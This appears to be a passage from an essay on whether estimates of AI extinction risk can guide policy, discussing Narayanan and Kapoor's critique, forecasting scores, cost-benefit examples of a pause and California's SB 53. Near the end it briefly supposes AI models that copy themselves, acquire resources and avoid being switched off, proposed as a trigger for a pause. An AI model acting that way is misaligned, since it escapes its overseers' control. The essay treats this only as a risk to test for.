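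Newsom signed two California bills that week, one creating a framework for independent organisations to check AI systems and the other creating a registry of AI auditors. Legislators had already written and passed both, so they can't be credited to Hubinger's 10% figure. Senator Bernie Sanders had already asked AI companies to pause in August, and later introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Hubinger's figure may still affect such proposals, but its effect would be hard to separate from that of Coxon's resignation and the summer's hacking incidents.

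Some critics objected to the claim itself. Khlaaf argued that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 largely fails this test, because Hubinger already thinks survival is more likely. But people can test some of the steps towards extinction, such as whether AI systems start to improve themselves without help. Xing accepted "handwaving" about superintelligence in casual conversation, but wanted a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences before anyone legislates. That standard is sensible for most laws, but less suitable for a danger that might give people only one chance to respond. Advocates of burdensome restrictions still have to explain why this danger is of that kind.

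Herbert Lin, who studies security at Stanford University, complained that very few AI people know or worry about nuclear weapons, which remain the more concrete threat. His complaint is about priorities, because even if AI is more likely to cause extinction, nuclear weapons already exist and governments have decades of experience in reducing the danger from them. Cynics suspect that the big AI companies warn about their products because regulation would keep out smaller competitors. That motive is a poor explanation for Coxon, who had just given up his job.

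### The case against using the probabilities

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI shouldn't guide policy at all. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they start from the principle that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster who wants to justify a restriction must therefore be able to convince a sceptic, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to try.

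Insurers estimate the risk of car crashes by counting past ones, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to estimate its risk this way. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low number, but it would describe today's technology and not the future systems people fear.

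A second way to estimate the risk is to calculate it from a reliable theory. That works for asteroids because impacts follow physical laws, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government. The third is to ask people for their judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

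A good track record doesn't make these judgments reliable, because scoring can't detect forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the two forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and then only very slightly. With the Brier score, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster scored better.

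The trillion figure assumes that the two people forecast different events, so luck affects each score separately. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and the figure falls to roughly 100,000. That is still unachievable in practice, since the tournament had 38 resolved questions by mid-2025.

They also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about existential risk. Under one common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so it's safer to guess high. They examine reasons for underestimation less closely because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That is a defensible political view, but it doesn't settle whether the estimates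 are too high overall.

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving more weight to superforecasters than to AI experts, if we give weight to either. The first results later weakened the case for this, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts had.

Cremer and Kemp's warning about very large stakes is more persuasive. They cite a calculation that the future could contain 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives. If so, a measure with a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of preventing extinction would save an expected 10¹⁸ lives, over a hundred million times the number of people alive today. Almost any sacrifice would then seem justified, even though nobody could distinguish that probability from zero.

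Another problem, raised by a reader of the essay, is that it's unclear what policies a forecaster is assuming. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be almost zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be absurd. With AI, forecasters may expect companies to make their systems safer anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. Surveys can reduce this problem by stating the assumption, as the Delphi study did with its two scenarios, but most don't.

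### Whether decisions imply probabilities anyway

Forecasters reply that governments still have to judge the risk even if they avoid numbers. A government that does nothing has in effect decided that the risk is too small to act on, and calling the risk "negligible" is an estimate too, though a vaguer one. Describing risk only in words also hides disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They take this as evidence that numbers are a poor way to communicate risk, but without the number nobody would have known what she meant by optimism.

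To decide whether a policy is worth its cost, a government may have to choose between the forecasters' and the AI experts' estimates of the risk. Suppose a pause in AI development would cost $500 billion and cut the risk of a catastrophe by a fifth, and a government values avoiding that catastrophe at $100 trillion. The pause is worth its cost if the risk is above 2.5%, because 2.5% × 1/5 × $100 trillion is $500 billion. The benefit is $600 billion if the risk is 3%, as the AI experts estimated, but only $76 billion if it is 0.38%, as the tournament superforecasters estimated.

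But a refusal to pause doesn't reveal which probability the government believes. It might accept the 3% but doubt that a pause would remove a fifth of the risk, or expect greater losses because China wouldn't join. It might also agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that it has no right to impose such losses for reasons it can't justify to the public. Inferring a government's probabilities from its decisions therefore requires several other assumptions, which the government should state as well.

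A doctoral researcher writing in the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus therefore proposes first working out the thresholds at which the probability of doom would change what someone does. In this example, arguing about whether the risk is 5% or 20% would be pointless, because the pause passes either way.

In the CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Whatever that evidence leaves unsettled is ignorance. He illustrates this with a die on which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, but you know only that between one and four of the six sides have stars.

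Two experts might both put the risk of a catastrophe at 25%. One assigns 25% to evidence for a catastrophe and 75% to evidence against it. The other assigns 0.1% and 0.3%, the same one-to-three ratio, and attributes the remaining 99.6% to ignorance. The second expert's answer is a strong reason to fund research before doing anything drastic, while the first expert's suggests that more research wouldn't help much. These figures are still subjective, so they don't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification, but they keep an expert's ignorance from being mistaken for knowledge.

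### Policies that don't depend on one number

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and are useful even if the risk is negligible. Suppose a rule requiring companies to report serious AI incidents costs $1 billion and saves $1.5 billion by helping them fix security holes and ordinary faults. The rule is worth having whether the risk of extinction is 10% or one in a million. Much of SB 53 might pass this test. It requires companies to publish how they manage risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The independent audits that experts favoured in the survey of 27 measures could also expose fraud and bias.

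However, Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, and even expect them to increase existential risk. Another reader objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also make sense if the risk turns out to be high. This seems right. In the invented example, a government that adopted only the reporting rule would do well if the risk were 0.38%, but if it were 10%, it would be giving up a pause worth $2 trillion for the sake of $500 billion.

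One way to handle this is to start with the least burdensome measures and decide in advance what evidence would justify more burdensome ones. SB 53 does this in a modest way by requiring a state department to review each year which models and developers the law should cover. A government could go further and commit to a pause if independent evaluators found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. People who disagree about the probability of extinction might agree on such a trigger, but not always. In the adversarial collaboration, that finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate only to about 1%, and in the example above they would still vote against the pause.
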